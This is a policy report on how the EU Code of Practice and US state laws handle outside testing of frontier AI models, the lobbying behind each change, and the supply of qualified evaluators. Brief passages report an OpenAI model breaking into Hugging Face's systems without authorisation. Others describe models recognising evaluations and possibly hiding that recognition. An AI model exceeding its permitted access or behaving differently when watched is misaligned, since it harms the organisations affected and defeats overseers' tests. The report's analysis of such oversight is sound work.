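Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, the day before the EU's duties began to apply. By September 2026 the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had shrunk, for unclear reasons, but it still included the big American signatories. The 21 companies that had signed all three chapters by then included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM.

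xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the promises on outside evaluators. It must show that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties in some other way.

Meta announced on July 18, 2025 that it would not sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* (2025), and it was still refusing in August 2026. The law firm also reports that the Commission had promised stricter checks on companies that didn't sign. Bug.hr's *I Meta prihvaća nova europska pravila za označavanje AI generiranih slika* reports that Meta did join a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, which doesn't involve letting outsiders test an unreleased model.

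The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba are also missing from the list, but their absence is not a public refusal like Meta's.

### Do signatories test more?

The table combines the September 2026 list, the testing record and Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025). *Indicator Risk Identification* lists the Code alongside the safety frameworks of five developers, but lists no framework for the three Chinese developers. A short entry in the last column may reflect poor information about a developer rather than a lack of testing.

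| Developer | Position on the Code | Framework listed in November 2025 | Outside testing known so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed in full | April 2025 | Private evaluators and the US and UK institutes, before release |
| Anthropic | Signed in full | May 2025 | Private evaluators and the US and UK institutes, before release |
| Google DeepMind | Signed in full, through Google | September 2025 | US testing agreement; UK test of Gemini 4 Argon; METR study |
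| xAI | Safety chapter only | August 2025 | US testing agreement from May 2026 |
| Meta | Refused | July 2025 | METR study in 2026 |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba | Not on the list | None | Outsiders can test their downloadable models after release |

Signatories have a longer record of outside testing than non-signatories, but companies that already tested were more likely to sign because they had less to change. As a hypothetical example, suppose signatories averaged four outside testers per major release before the Code and five after it, while non-signatories stayed at one. The gap would have grown from three testers to four, so the Code could account for at most one of the four, and a more dangerous new model might also explain that increase.

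The companies' own statements support this explanation. In explaining its decision to sign the Code, Anthropic cited almost two years of experience with its own safety policy. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) similarly presents outside testing as something the company has done for years. Both companies benefit from looking like leaders, but outsiders did test GPT-4 long before the Code existed.

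Meta is a useful comparison because it develops similar products but refused to sign the Code. Its framework is dated July 14, 2025, four days before it announced its refusal, so a developer could publish a framework without accepting the Code. Meta had also promised one at the Seoul AI summit in 2024. It took part in the METR study, which shows that it will work with at least one outside evaluator without having signed, but a study that several companies joined is little evidence of how Meta tests each new model.

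A change in testing at xAI would be better evidence of EU influence than a change at OpenAI, because xAI had much less of a testing record when it signed the chapter on outside evaluation. xAI reached an agreement with the American institute nine months after the EU's duties began to apply. But Google and Microsoft reached agreements at the same time, when the White House was considering compulsory reviews, so pressure from the US government is the more likely cause.

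Chinese developers are even harder to compare because they also face Chinese rules. Outsiders can download many of their models and test them without the developers' help. For example, the American institute published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. Such tests happen after release and do not show whether the developer was preparing for EU law.

### Frameworks that cite the Code

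The clearest sign of EU law's influence is OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI (2026) announced it on May 28, 2026, about two months before EU enforcement began. The framework names the Code and uses its four risk categories. One of these, harmful manipulation, is not a catastrophic risk under California law, so OpenAI probably included it because of Europe. The framework's definition of severe harm also uses California's thresholds for deaths and damage.

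OpenAI gives less weight to testing for manipulation than to testing for the EU's other three risk categories. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release often handles the risk better than evaluation beforehand. For the other three categories, it already estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. OpenAI has included manipulation in a document covering its models generally, but this has not yet led to a comparable testing programme.

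Anthropic keeps its legal and voluntary commitments in separate documents. It describes one framework as its way of complying with SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", which could include the Code but doesn't name it. Its voluntary safety policy sets out what it considers best practice, even where that differs from the law. If more companies do this, readers will more easily see which promises came from regulation.

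The Code can also spread through templates. METR (2025) published an example framework based primarily on the Code, and secondarily on SB 53 and companies' existing policies. It has sections on independent external evaluators and on the exemption for similarly safe models. A developer that copied the framework would adopt much of the Code without signing it.

### Have other legislatures copied the Code?

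SB 53's author added disclosure duties to the bill in July 2025, the same month the Commission published the final Code. Drafts of the Code had been public for months, so the author could have copied from them. Both texts require a safety framework, a report on each new model and notice of serious incidents.

California's SB 53 has no conditions comparable to the EU Code's on outside evaluators' independence, time and access, and its computing threshold matches the one in Biden's 2023 order, not the AI Act's. The legislature also stated that large developers already had safety frameworks, so the law more likely drew on American practice than on EU rules. New York then followed California, so any European influence on its law probably came through California's.

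SB 813, California's later law on voluntary verification organisations, is a better candidate for EU influence because its wording on independence closely resembles the Code's. However, both groups of drafters could have used an older text on auditing.

California does not accept compliance with EU law in place of compliance with its own. SB 53 lets the state recognise equivalent federal rules for incident reports, and Illinois also recognises some federal requirements. A developer could send the same test results to EU and California authorities, but it would be complying with two separate laws.

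South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and Japan passed its AI promotion law in May 2025. Lawmakers in both countries acted too early to copy evaluation terms from the final Code, which came out in July 2025. They could have borrowed from the EU AI Act, but it doesn't require outside evaluators. Any terms borrowed from the Code would have to appear in later regulations or guidance.

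### American practice in a European code

Influence also ran from the United States to Europe. American developers were publishing safety frameworks and inviting outside testers before the EU had a Code. OpenAI credits METR with introducing responsible scaling policies, which tie stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the Code's safety measures with what companies already did. An American company that now follows the Code may partly be following a European version of its own earlier policy.

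CSET nevertheless judged that the safety chapter went far beyond current industry practice. Both claims can be true if the basic idea is American and the detailed requirements are European. The best place to look for a Brussels effect is therefore where the Code's requirements exceed what developers were already doing, such as outside tests for manipulation or a testing period of about 20 business days.

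On those points, the early record is disappointing. OpenAI's list of outside tests for GPT-5 did not include manipulation, and evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both models came out in the first two months after the EU's duties began to apply, so developers may have done more since. But if the Code had already changed their practices, one would expect outside tests to cover manipulation and evaluators to have more time.

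The EU's recent simplification of its digital rules could weaken its influence further. After the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, a developer might reasonably wonder whether the EU would also retreat from its rules for frontier models, and delay preparing for them. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has urged the AI Office not to waste energy on "niche concerns", Entrevue reports. His Irish colleague Michael McNamara fears that the Trump administration will treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests.

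So far, though, the retreat has not extended to general-purpose models. The Omnibus left the Commission's power to fine their developers in place, and within a month of gaining that power the Commission was asking about independent external evaluations. Mondaq reports that a parallel set of questions, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies that had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Because companies were questioned even though they had stayed out of those talks, Meta and the Chinese developers have some reason to prepare evidence about outside testing even if they never sign.

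## Does early compliance buy influence over the rules?

The rules clearly include practices that developers already followed. It is much harder to find a case where testing early gave a company more influence over the rules than a rival that tested little. One way to look for such a case is to trace the duty to involve outside parties through successive drafts in the EU, California, New York and Illinois, and check who asked for each change.

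Influence over a rule can mean several things. A company may get meetings with the drafters, though they may still reject its arguments. It may get its preferred wording into the text, or avoid a stricter duty that the drafters were considering. Drafters may also turn its existing practice, such as publishing a system card, into a legal requirement (codification), even if the company never lobbied for it.

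### The EU Code kept the duty and added exemptions

Under the Code's first draft, from November 2024, signatories would "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" of models with systemic risk, as quoted in The Decoder's *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft*. The draft suggested the AI Office as one possible tester. "Sufficient" was open to interpretation, but the clause didn't exempt similar models or developers that couldn't find a tester.

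The drafters published a third version in March 2025 and took comments until the end of that month. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, asks them to make outside assessment optional. It argues that the AI Act lets developers choose internal testing, that the science of evaluation is young, and that few outsiders are qualified to do the work. Under its proposal, the Code would only encourage an outside assessment before release, and only if three conditions held:

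- the new model posed additional risks compared with existing ones;
- the developer lacked the expertise to assess those risks itself;
- the developer could find qualified assessors.

The final Code kept the duty for signatories. But its two exemptions, for similarly safe models and for failed searches, largely overlap with the conditions about additional risks and qualified assessors. The Code dropped the condition about in-house expertise, which would have been the most valuable to a large developer because a company with a strong internal team would never have needed an outsider.

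This looks like a partial success for the paper's author, but the drafters may have arrived at the exemptions on their own. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) already told developers to consider "safe originator models" when analysing risk, so the drafters had considered letting a new model rely on an older one before the paper responded to them. It is also unclear whether the paper's author used outside evaluators, so even a clear success would not show whether early testing is rewarded.

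The paper's other requests had mixed results. It asked the drafters to remove a risk assessment due four weeks after a developer notified the Commission of a model, and the final Code has no such assessment. It also asked them to take harmful manipulation off the list of risks that every signatory must examine, but they refused. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) adds that the drafters removed protections for whistleblowers. The drafters therefore kept outside assessment in the final round while making concessions on other points.

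Torchio and Goodger cite a campaign group's finding that industry had privileged access to Commission meetings and dedicated workshops. They also report that experts in the working groups found the process much less transparent from around the third draft, and that the US administration tried to influence the outcome. Their paper for the European Policy Centre in Brussels thanks experts from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules. Torchio and Goodger were therefore likely to notice industry's gains, but they still call the final Code an acceptable compromise.

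The workshops were for companies that provide models, and nothing suggests that the organisers considered a company's testing record before inviting it. All of the participants, about 1,000 in total, could respond to the written consultations, which drew 427, 354 and 336 submissions in successive rounds. Only a handful of frontier developers had workshops as well.

Developers' main leverage was probably their ability to refuse to sign the code, since a code with no signatories would have been useless to the Commission. Torchio and Goodger report that companies repeatedly threatened to stay out. A developer that already invited outside testers could hardly call a duty to do so intolerable, so early compliance may have weakened its bargaining position on this point.

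Early testing may have influenced the drafters in the other direction, by showing that the duty was feasible. A few weeks after the consultation closed, OpenAI named five outside organisations that had tested o3. That made it harder to argue that a large developer couldn't find outside testers. In Denicolò's model, a leader's example leads to a stricter rule in roughly this way. The drafters said that industry best practice had informed their work, but they did not link their decision to keep this duty to any particular company's tests.

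### New York removed its audit before the vote

California's vetoed bill SB 1047 included outside audits. MultiState's *The RAISE Act* explains that SB 1047 inspired the bill that New York Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced in March 2025.

The original bill, the New York State Senate's *A. 6453*, required an independent audit every year. The auditor would have seen unredacted documents, assessed the developer's internal controls, reported any failures to comply and signed the report. The developer would then have published a redacted copy.

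The auditor would have had to check compliance with a whole section of the law, including a duty to put appropriate safeguards in place and a ban on deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have required judging whether the safeguards were good enough, not only whether the company had followed its own document.

Law firms and others disagree about when New York's bill lost its outside audit requirement, but the bill texts show that it was gone by the time legislators passed the bill. The B print, New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), has no outside audit, only a requirement that developers review their own safety protocols each year. The 2026 amendment, on the New York State Senate website, identifies the article it repeals as the one proposed in the B prints. The state Senate passed the bill on June 12, 2025, according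 to a press release by its sponsor there, Gounardes (2025), *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), however, the law that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 still had the audit, and the March 2026 amendments removed it.

In July 2025 a California committee described New York's bill as having both an audit requirement and fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat offences. The original print had the audit requirement but set the fines as a percentage of training costs, while the B print had the dollar fines but no audit requirement. The committee's footnote links to the A print, which came between them. If that version had both, it would explain the committee's mistake and mean that legislators removed the audit requirement in the last rewrite before the vote.

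Hochul's negotiations and Trump's order against state AI laws, both in December, came too late to explain why the audit requirement was removed. The bill texts do not show who wanted this change. Developers had a motive to oppose the requirement, but the sponsors may also have given it up to win votes or decided there were too few auditors.

Governor Hochul's influence is easier to see in the later amendments. Cooley reports that she signed on condition that lawmakers amend the law in 2026. The amendments removed the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and cut the maximum fines by 90%. For a developer that had spent $1 billion on training its frontier models, the maximum fine for a first violation was $50 million in the original print, $10 million in the B print and $1 million in the amended law.

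Most of the new text came from California's SB 53, so a company that had won a concession in California could also get it in New York without having to ask. But New York kept its stricter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours compared with California's 15 days, and gave a new state office power to consider additional reporting or publication requirements.

### California added an audit and took it out

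California did things in the opposite order. The first substantive version of SB 53 covered whistleblowers and public computing. State senator Scott Wiener added disclosure duties in July 2025, after a group of experts appointed by the governor issued its report. The group also recommended outside assessment of risks.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 16 hearing, records that Wiener agreed to add annual audits from 2030. The committee gave the experts' report as its main reason, but it also cited New York's passage of the RAISE Act as a sign that auditing mattered, even though New York had dropped the audit requirement before passing the act.

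California's proposed audit was also milder than New York's original one. The auditor would have checked whether a developer had substantially complied with its own safety protocol, and whether the protocol was clear enough to determine compliance.

The enacted law has no audit requirement, and it also omits an earlier disclosure requirement that mattered more for external evaluation. The July 8 version would have required developers that contracted with outside assessors to publish how much access the assessors had before release, how long they had it, and whether they were independent. Developers would also have had to disclose any limits they placed on the assessors' work or on what the assessors could tell the public and government officials. The enacted law only requires large developers to summarise the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved.

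That disclosure requirement would have taken effect years before the first audit and covered tests of the models themselves. If a developer had given a contracted evaluator only a few days with a new model, readers would have learned this from the developer's own report. Even a company with a good record of inviting testers might prefer the vaguer wording.

The committee's analysis lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opposed to the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups as opposed unless legislators amended it. The analysis records their positions on a version that didn't yet include the audit, so their listed opposition can't show that they got the audit removed, though they probably disliked it.

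Newsom's earlier veto of SB 1047 was another possible cause, because Wiener had lost that bill and had good reason to drop anything that might endanger the next one. However, the passages of the veto message that the committee quotes do not criticise audits. Newsom objected that SB 1047 singled out the largest models, ignored how people used them and lacked an empirical basis.

### A threshold from Anthropic

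A developer's proposal is easier to trace in the bill's rule on who had to comply. The committee limited the bill to developers with annual revenue above $100 million and noted that Anthropic had recently mentioned this threshold. Anthropic published its proposal for a transparency law on July 7, nine days before the hearing.

This is probably the best example of a company that already used outside evaluators getting its own proposal into a bill. But the threshold did not obviously help Anthropic, which is far above it. It exempted start-ups, which was also the committee's stated aim, and the governor's experts had separately warned against relying on computing power alone. The legislature later raised the figure to $500 million. Anthropic may have supplied a convenient number for an exemption legislators already wanted.

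The idea of a revenue test spread further than the specific threshold. New York originally defined large developers by their spending on computing, but its amendments adopted California's revenue test, which Illinois also uses. Neither state needed a new proposal from Anthropic to adopt the test.

### Illinois kept the audit

The audit requirement in Illinois's SB 315 closely resembles the one New York deleted, including the provisions on unredacted documents and a signed report. The Illinois drafters may have used the original version of New York's bill or a related bill. The requirement seems to have come from earlier legislation, and there is no sign that it started as a developer's voluntary practice.

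When Illinois legislators voted on SB 315 in May 2026, newer models had made lawmakers more worried about frontier AI than a year earlier. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, also lists the bill among the state laws the company has backed, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He doesn't say when OpenAI backed it or whether the company asked for the audit. Supporting the bill also put little burden on OpenAI, because the audit would not begin until 2028 and Congress might displace it first.

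The table brings together what is known about the origin of each change.

| Change | Who is known to have asked | Did they already use outside evaluators? | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code: duty kept, with two exemptions | The unsigned paper's author wanted it optional | Unknown | Drafters' own ideas; threats not to sign; US pressure |
| RAISE Act: audit removed by June 2025 | Nobody on record | Unknown | Possibly the search for votes |
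| SB 53: audit added in July 2025 | The Assembly committee | Not a developer | Experts' report; New York's earlier text |
| SB 53: revenue threshold added | The committee, citing Anthropic | Anthropic did | Wish to spare start-ups |
| SB 53: audit removed and disclosure weakened | Nobody on record | Unknown | Trade group opposition; the 2024 veto |
| RAISE Act: release ban removed and fines cut in 2026 | Governor Hochul | Not a developer | Alignment with California; federal pressure |
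| SB 315: audit kept | OpenAI says it supported the bill | OpenAI did | Alarm about newer models |

There is no public record of anyone asking for the two deletions that helped developers most. Early testers may have argued for or against them in private meetings, or stayed out of it.

### What companies that tested little obtained

There is no sign that companies that complied early got more access to the people drafting the rules than companies that rarely invited outside evaluators. Meta was as eligible for the EU's workshops as OpenAI, and a trade association can meet a legislator without ever having built a model.

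Companies with little outside testing got no less relief from stricter duties than the others, because California dropped its audit requirement for every developer. They may have gained more from the weaker disclosure rule, because they had more to hide. This is the free-rider problem described in models of voluntary agreements.

It is less clear whether early testing helps developers get the particular wording they request. Anthropic had a testing record, and its threshold was adopted. The German filing came from a requester whose testing record is unknown. One assessment was removed, but the request to make outside evaluation optional failed. Two requesters in different political systems are too few to support a pattern. Convincing evidence would require two developers, one that tested early and one that didn't, making opposing requests about the same clause.

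Only codification depends on early practice by definition, because it means writing existing practice into law. The California committee left an unusually clear record of how this happens. It read passages that the governor's experts had quoted from Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's system card for o3. In both, the company reported how close its model was to a danger threshold the company had set. The committee concluded that such thresholds were common across the industry and useful to outsiders, and had Wiener add them to the bill. The thresholds remained in the enacted law, and New York copied them.

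OpenAI and Google didn't need to lobby to influence the rules, because they had published something clear enough for a legislator to use. A company that had tested just as carefully but kept its methods private would not have had this effect, so this kind of influence seems to depend more on publishing than on testing.

Academics also carried ideas between companies and governments. Rishi Bommasani, who is listed first on the California experts' report, was a vice-chair of the EU Code's working group on transparency and copyright. SB 53's sponsors said some of its required disclosures mirrored the Foundation Model Transparency Index. An idea that began in one company's system card could reach a statute through a university, which would make it hard to tell whose influence put it there.

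### Workable standards or a bar set by the companies

The case for codification is that officials write better rules when they can see what works. New York's original audit requirement, written without that evidence, would have started when the law took effect, 90 days after enactment, and it required auditors to follow "best practices" in a field that had hardly any. Four months later, California's committee thought the market for auditors needed until 2030 to develop. The two states can't both have been right about how soon a developer could find a competent auditor, and a few years of voluntary audits would have helped settle the question.

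Published practice also lets outsiders check a developer's claims. If a developer states the score at which it considers a model dangerous, an independent tester can run the same test and see whether the developer reported the model's score honestly. The California committee made this argument for thresholds, and it is a good one. A regulator starting from nothing would need years to devise equivalent measures for every risk, and the models would have changed by then.

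The case against codifying a practice is that the people who devised it had an interest in making it easy to follow. The California committee compared developers' self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. Under its proposed audit, an outside auditor would have checked whether the developer complied with its own protocol, so the developer would still have set the standard. The auditor might have complained that a protocol was unclear, but would not have faulted it for being undemanding.

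Lehane concedes much of this, writing that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks" and that democratically accountable standards should replace this private system.

Codification is more likely to amount to capture when drafters copy a level of effort, such as how long testers get or how much they see, because they may fix it at whatever companies found convenient that year. Copying a format, such as a system card or a published threshold, lets readers compare companies and leaves later lawmakers free to ask for more. The state laws have mostly copied formats. The EU Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough testing time, which is more than some evaluators were getting when the Code came out.

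The accusation of capture is therefore more persuasive when applied to what legislators left out than to what they copied. Legislators in both New York and California drafted a demanding version of the duty to involve outsiders and then removed it, which suited the whole industry.

Even so, an official can agree with a company because the company is right. The German filing and the California committee both said that qualified outsiders were scarce. The filing concluded that outside assessment should be optional, and the committee concluded that audits should be compulsory but start later. In both cases the shortage was a reason to adjust the duty, even if a lobbyist raised it.

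### Anthropic's endorsement and OpenAI's reverse federalism

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, shortly before the legislature passed it. Anthropic already published a safety policy and invited outside testers, so the law would change little for the company, and supporting it put some pressure on rivals that disclosed less. The endorsement doesn't show whether Anthropic wanted to keep the audit requirement that was dropped from the bill. A year later it offered embedded evaluators more access than the audit would have required, but its models and the politics had changed by then.

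OpenAI set out its own strategy on September 9, 2026, which Lehane called reverse federalism. States would converge on common safeguards, which would become a national baseline in practice, and Congress would then write that baseline into federal law. He listed SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as laws OpenAI had supported, along with independent audits in a Massachusetts bill. He did not say when the support began, which matters because endorsing a bill while legislators are still debating it carries a risk that praising an enacted law does not.

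He also endorsed four more California bills, including SB 813 on verification organisations and AB 1405 on auditors. He acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the four, and said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. He did not say which ones, and not endorsing a bill is different from opposing it. OpenAI had other reasons to look cooperative so soon after the Hugging Face attack.

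OpenAI's support came after all four bills had passed the legislature, so it could have encouraged Newsom to sign them but was too late to change their wording. SB 813 doesn't require any developer to hire an assessor, and Lehane wrote that OpenAI would prefer Congress to require independent technical assessments.

Six days later, OpenAI supported such a requirement. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) reports that Lehane backed parts of the FRONTIER Act at a meeting with lawmakers, and that this was the first time the company had supported a federal mandate for outside review. This goes well beyond endorsing disclosures the company already made. One possible motive is to raise rivals' costs. Another is the reason OpenAI gave, that its models had become too dangerous for voluntary rules.

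The version of the FRONTIER Act then before Congress would have displaced much of the state legislation that Lehane had just praised. Reverse federalism could therefore mean that states keep raising the baseline and Congress makes each improvement national, or that Congress adopts today's baseline and stops states from going further. Lehane wrote that harmonisation "does not mean freezing requirements in place", which supports the first reading. But OpenAI had backed only parts of the bill, and CBS News does not report the company's view of the clause on state law. OpenAI's response to the November proposal, which would leave stricter state laws standing, should be better evidence of its position.

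Lehane also described a duty that OpenAI had advocated in California. A developer would have to give another organisation prompt written notice if its model got past that organisation's security controls without authorisation and "materially" accessed, altered or destroyed the organisation's protected systems or confidential information. OpenAI had just had this kind of accident, the break-in at Hugging Face. The word "materially" would leave a developer some room to decide that a small intrusion didn't count. If California's 2027 legislation includes that word, it will be an unusually clear example of a developer's requested wording becoming law. OpenAI's authority on the subject would have come from the break-in and had little to do with its record of early testing.

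## Are there enough qualified evaluators?

There is probably a shortage of qualified evaluators, but headcount is not the main problem. By a rough calculation, existing and proposed laws would create work for about 40 to 70 full-time evaluators, and the UK AI Security Institute alone has more than 100 technical staff. But developers can't simply hire the institute's staff, few organisations can test for every risk, and developers tend to need evaluators at the same time.

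### How much work the laws would create

The laws use thresholds to define which developers they cover, so any count is an assumption. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, puts the number of frontier laboratories at roughly five. The calculation below uses five for the EU Code and six for Illinois, because Meta refused to sign the Code but would have to comply in Illinois. It uses eight for the FRONTIER Act's audit, which has a lower revenue threshold, and five for the bill's licensed verifiers.

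An evaluator-month is one person's full-time work for a month. For the Code, assume that each developer makes three releases a year that need external evaluation for all four risks. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 5.5, among other models, within eight months of 2026, but some upgrades would qualify for the exemption for similarly safe models. Assume also that evaluating each risk takes three people two months, with one month for testing (the Code's example is 20 business days) and one for preparation and writing up.

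The best available guide to verifier staffing is Apollo's pilot at OpenAI, which uses six people for four months. The compliance audit figure of four people for three months is a guess.

| Duty | Developers | Times a year | Evaluator-months each time | Evaluator-months a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, tests before release | 5 | 3 | 4 risks × 3 people × 2 months = 24 | 360 |
| Illinois audit, from 2028 | 6 | 1 | 4 people × 3 months = 12 | 72 |
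| FRONTIER Act bill, audit | 8 | 1 | 4 people × 3 months = 12 | 96 |
| FRONTIER Act bill, licensed verifier | 5 | 2 | 6 people × 4 months = 24 | 240 |

The Code and the Illinois audit together require 432 evaluator-months. If the FRONTIER Act replaced the Illinois audit, the total would be 696. If each evaluator spends ten months a year on this work and the rest on leave and training, these totals correspond to about 43 and 70 people.

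These totals could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. If the exemption removed two of the four risks from a typical release, the Code would require only 180 evaluator-months. With six releases a year and teams of six, it would require 1,440. A verifier could also reuse tests that a developer commissioned for the Code, which would reduce the combined total.

Voluntary work competes for the same people. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* reports that METR's team at Anthropic has six people. Keeping them there for a year would take 72 evaluator-months, as much as the whole Illinois audit requirement in the table. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, told the magazine that six people were far too few for one frontier laboratory, since large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. If he is right, the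 estimate for verifiers is too low.

### Who could do it

| Evaluator | Main subjects | People | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Autonomy, loss of control, monitoring | Fewer than 50 full-time staff | About $71 million in commitments over six months of 2026 |
| Apollo Research | Deception and covert subversion | Five full-time hires in the second half of 2024; six people on the OpenAI pilot | Still seeking long-term donors in December 2024 |
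| UK AI Security Institute | Cyberattack, chemistry and biology, safeguards, autonomy | More than 100 technical staff | About £66 million a year |
| Vals AI | Performance on industry-specific tasks | About 30, up from eight within a year | $40 million funding round in August 2026 |

Transluce, SecureBio, Irregular and Faculty (Accenture's AI business) add to this supply, though it is unclear how many of their staff work on frontier models.

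METR lists at least 25 technical staff, besides its leaders and the people who handle operations and policy. Between March and early November 2026, it published at least ten assessments of AI companies or their models, according to its *Updates* and *Featured Research*. Only two of these were pre-deployment tests of a particular model, one of GPT-5.6 Sol and one of Claude Opus 5.5. The assumptions for the Code imply 60 tests a year, with 15 major releases each tested for four risks.

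On August 14, 2026, METR announced that it had raised $71 million in commitments over six months. Press reports have compared this with the $13.6 million it received in 2024, but donors may pay such commitments over several years, so METR's annual income has not necessarily grown fivefold. The 2024 figure comes from METR's tax return. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* lists it as $13,603,035 in contributions, 99.7% of METR's revenue. METR spent $8.2 million in 2024, so $71 million would last more than eight years at that rate.

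METR will presumably spend much faster than that, because hiring has become more expensive. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, told Business Insider that METR was short of talent, not money. METR was then advertising salaries of up to $503,000. The best-paid person in the 2024 return received about $274,000, including benefits and pay from related organisations.

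In December 2024, the month OpenAI published Apollo's results on o1, Apollo Research (2024) said it was still looking for recurring seven-figure commitments from donors and that fundraising took up much of its leaders' time. By May 2026, it was opening a Washington office and planning several rounds of hiring, according to *Apollo Update May 2026* (Apollo Research, 2026).

Money should not be hard to find if developers have to pay. If an evaluator costs $500,000 a year, including computing and overheads, seventy would cost $35 million a year. That is about 0.2% of what five developers would together spend on AI per year, on average, if each spent just enough to count as very large under the FRONTIER Act.

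### Why more money doesn't quickly produce more tests

A team that can test for loss of control may know nothing about viruses. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role's work. No small organisation can manage this alone. METR could double in size and still be unable to do the biological tests the Code requires.

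Some of the work also requires the government's classified information and secure computers. Khan points out that officials would need clearances and interagency data-sharing arrangements to use them in model tests, and that these do not exist in usable form. A private evaluator would need at least some of the same clearances to judge a nuclear risk properly.

Evaluators also have to protect what developers show them. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key for using public AI models, and that they later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. But an organisation of fewer than 50 people that holds several developers' confidential information is an obvious target, and the security it needs is a large fixed cost for a new competitor.

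Developers give METR free use of their models, so computing is less of a problem for it than it might be. METR has also released Hawk, its software for running tests on a large scale, which at least one government unit uses.

Time and access are harder to get. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, METR, Apollo and CAISI, the American testing centre, all lack the time and model access they need for rigorous tests. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic studying whether the company's models were greatly speeding up its research. The study covered a single question and took almost three times the Code's example period.

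Release dates also bunch together. Under the assumptions in the table, evaluations under the Code would occupy 30 people on average, and each release would need 12 people for two months. In September and early October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google launched at least four major models. Testing four at once would have required 48 people. Evaluators that kept enough staff for such a month would have too little work for them in a quiet month, unless the staff had research to return to.

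One solution is to check whole companies periodically instead of checking each model at its public release. This would spread the work more evenly and cover models that the public can't use yet. In early 2026, METR examined agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a single month, and published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) about two months later. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June argues that periodic company-wide checks are much more promising than release checks for risks from misaligned models. But a model released just after one check could be available for months before the next, so high-risk releases would still need their own tests.

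### Missing methods

For some risks, nobody has agreed what a competent test looks like. According to Khan, loss of control and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development, have no accepted measure, and even cyber and weapons risks lack agreed methods. More evaluators would help develop these methods, but hiring them will not produce a valid test by next spring.

Models are also becoming better at recognising tests. Apollo Research (2026) notes that Anthropic's Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark all speculated in their reasoning that they were being tested. It expects more capable models to be better at concealing that they recognise a test. An evaluator who can't see a model's reasoning may record good behaviour that would not last outside the test. Hiring a second evaluator with the same access would not solve this problem.

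Results also depend on the tools and software around the model, so OpenAI recommends that evaluation reports state which claim the setup was designed for. This is sensible, but a professional standard would also have to specify who is competent to run the test and what they must do when a result is unclear. Accountants and bank examiners had decades to develop such rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, which METR helped to launch according to its February *Progress Report* (2026), could be a place to write them for AI evaluators.

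### Who pays and who may publish

METR takes no payment for assessing companies and refuses donations from frontier developers' employees. Its donors include foundations, individuals and the UK AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the EU's AI Office. But it does use free computing from developers, so a company that disliked its findings could make its research more expensive. The company could also stop inviting METR to assess it.

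Donors in effect pay to evaluate some very rich companies. Their funding protects METR from commercial pressure, but it may not suit a legal duty that continues every year, since donors can lose interest. An evaluator that charges fees has a steadier income but a stronger reason to keep its clients happy. It has only five possible clients, so a lost one would be hard to replace. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, raised this worry with CNBC, asking what happens after an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?"

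Investors also put pressure on evaluators. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for over $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which counts in its favour. But a start-up that hopes a developer will buy it has a reason to avoid embarrassing that developer.

People also move between developers and evaluators. Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before she founded METR. Somebody who has trained frontier models knows where to look for problems, and a ban on hiring such people would make the shortage much worse. The risk of bias is greater when an evaluator hopes for a job at the company under review. California's AB 1405 will forbid auditors from seeking such a job during an audit.

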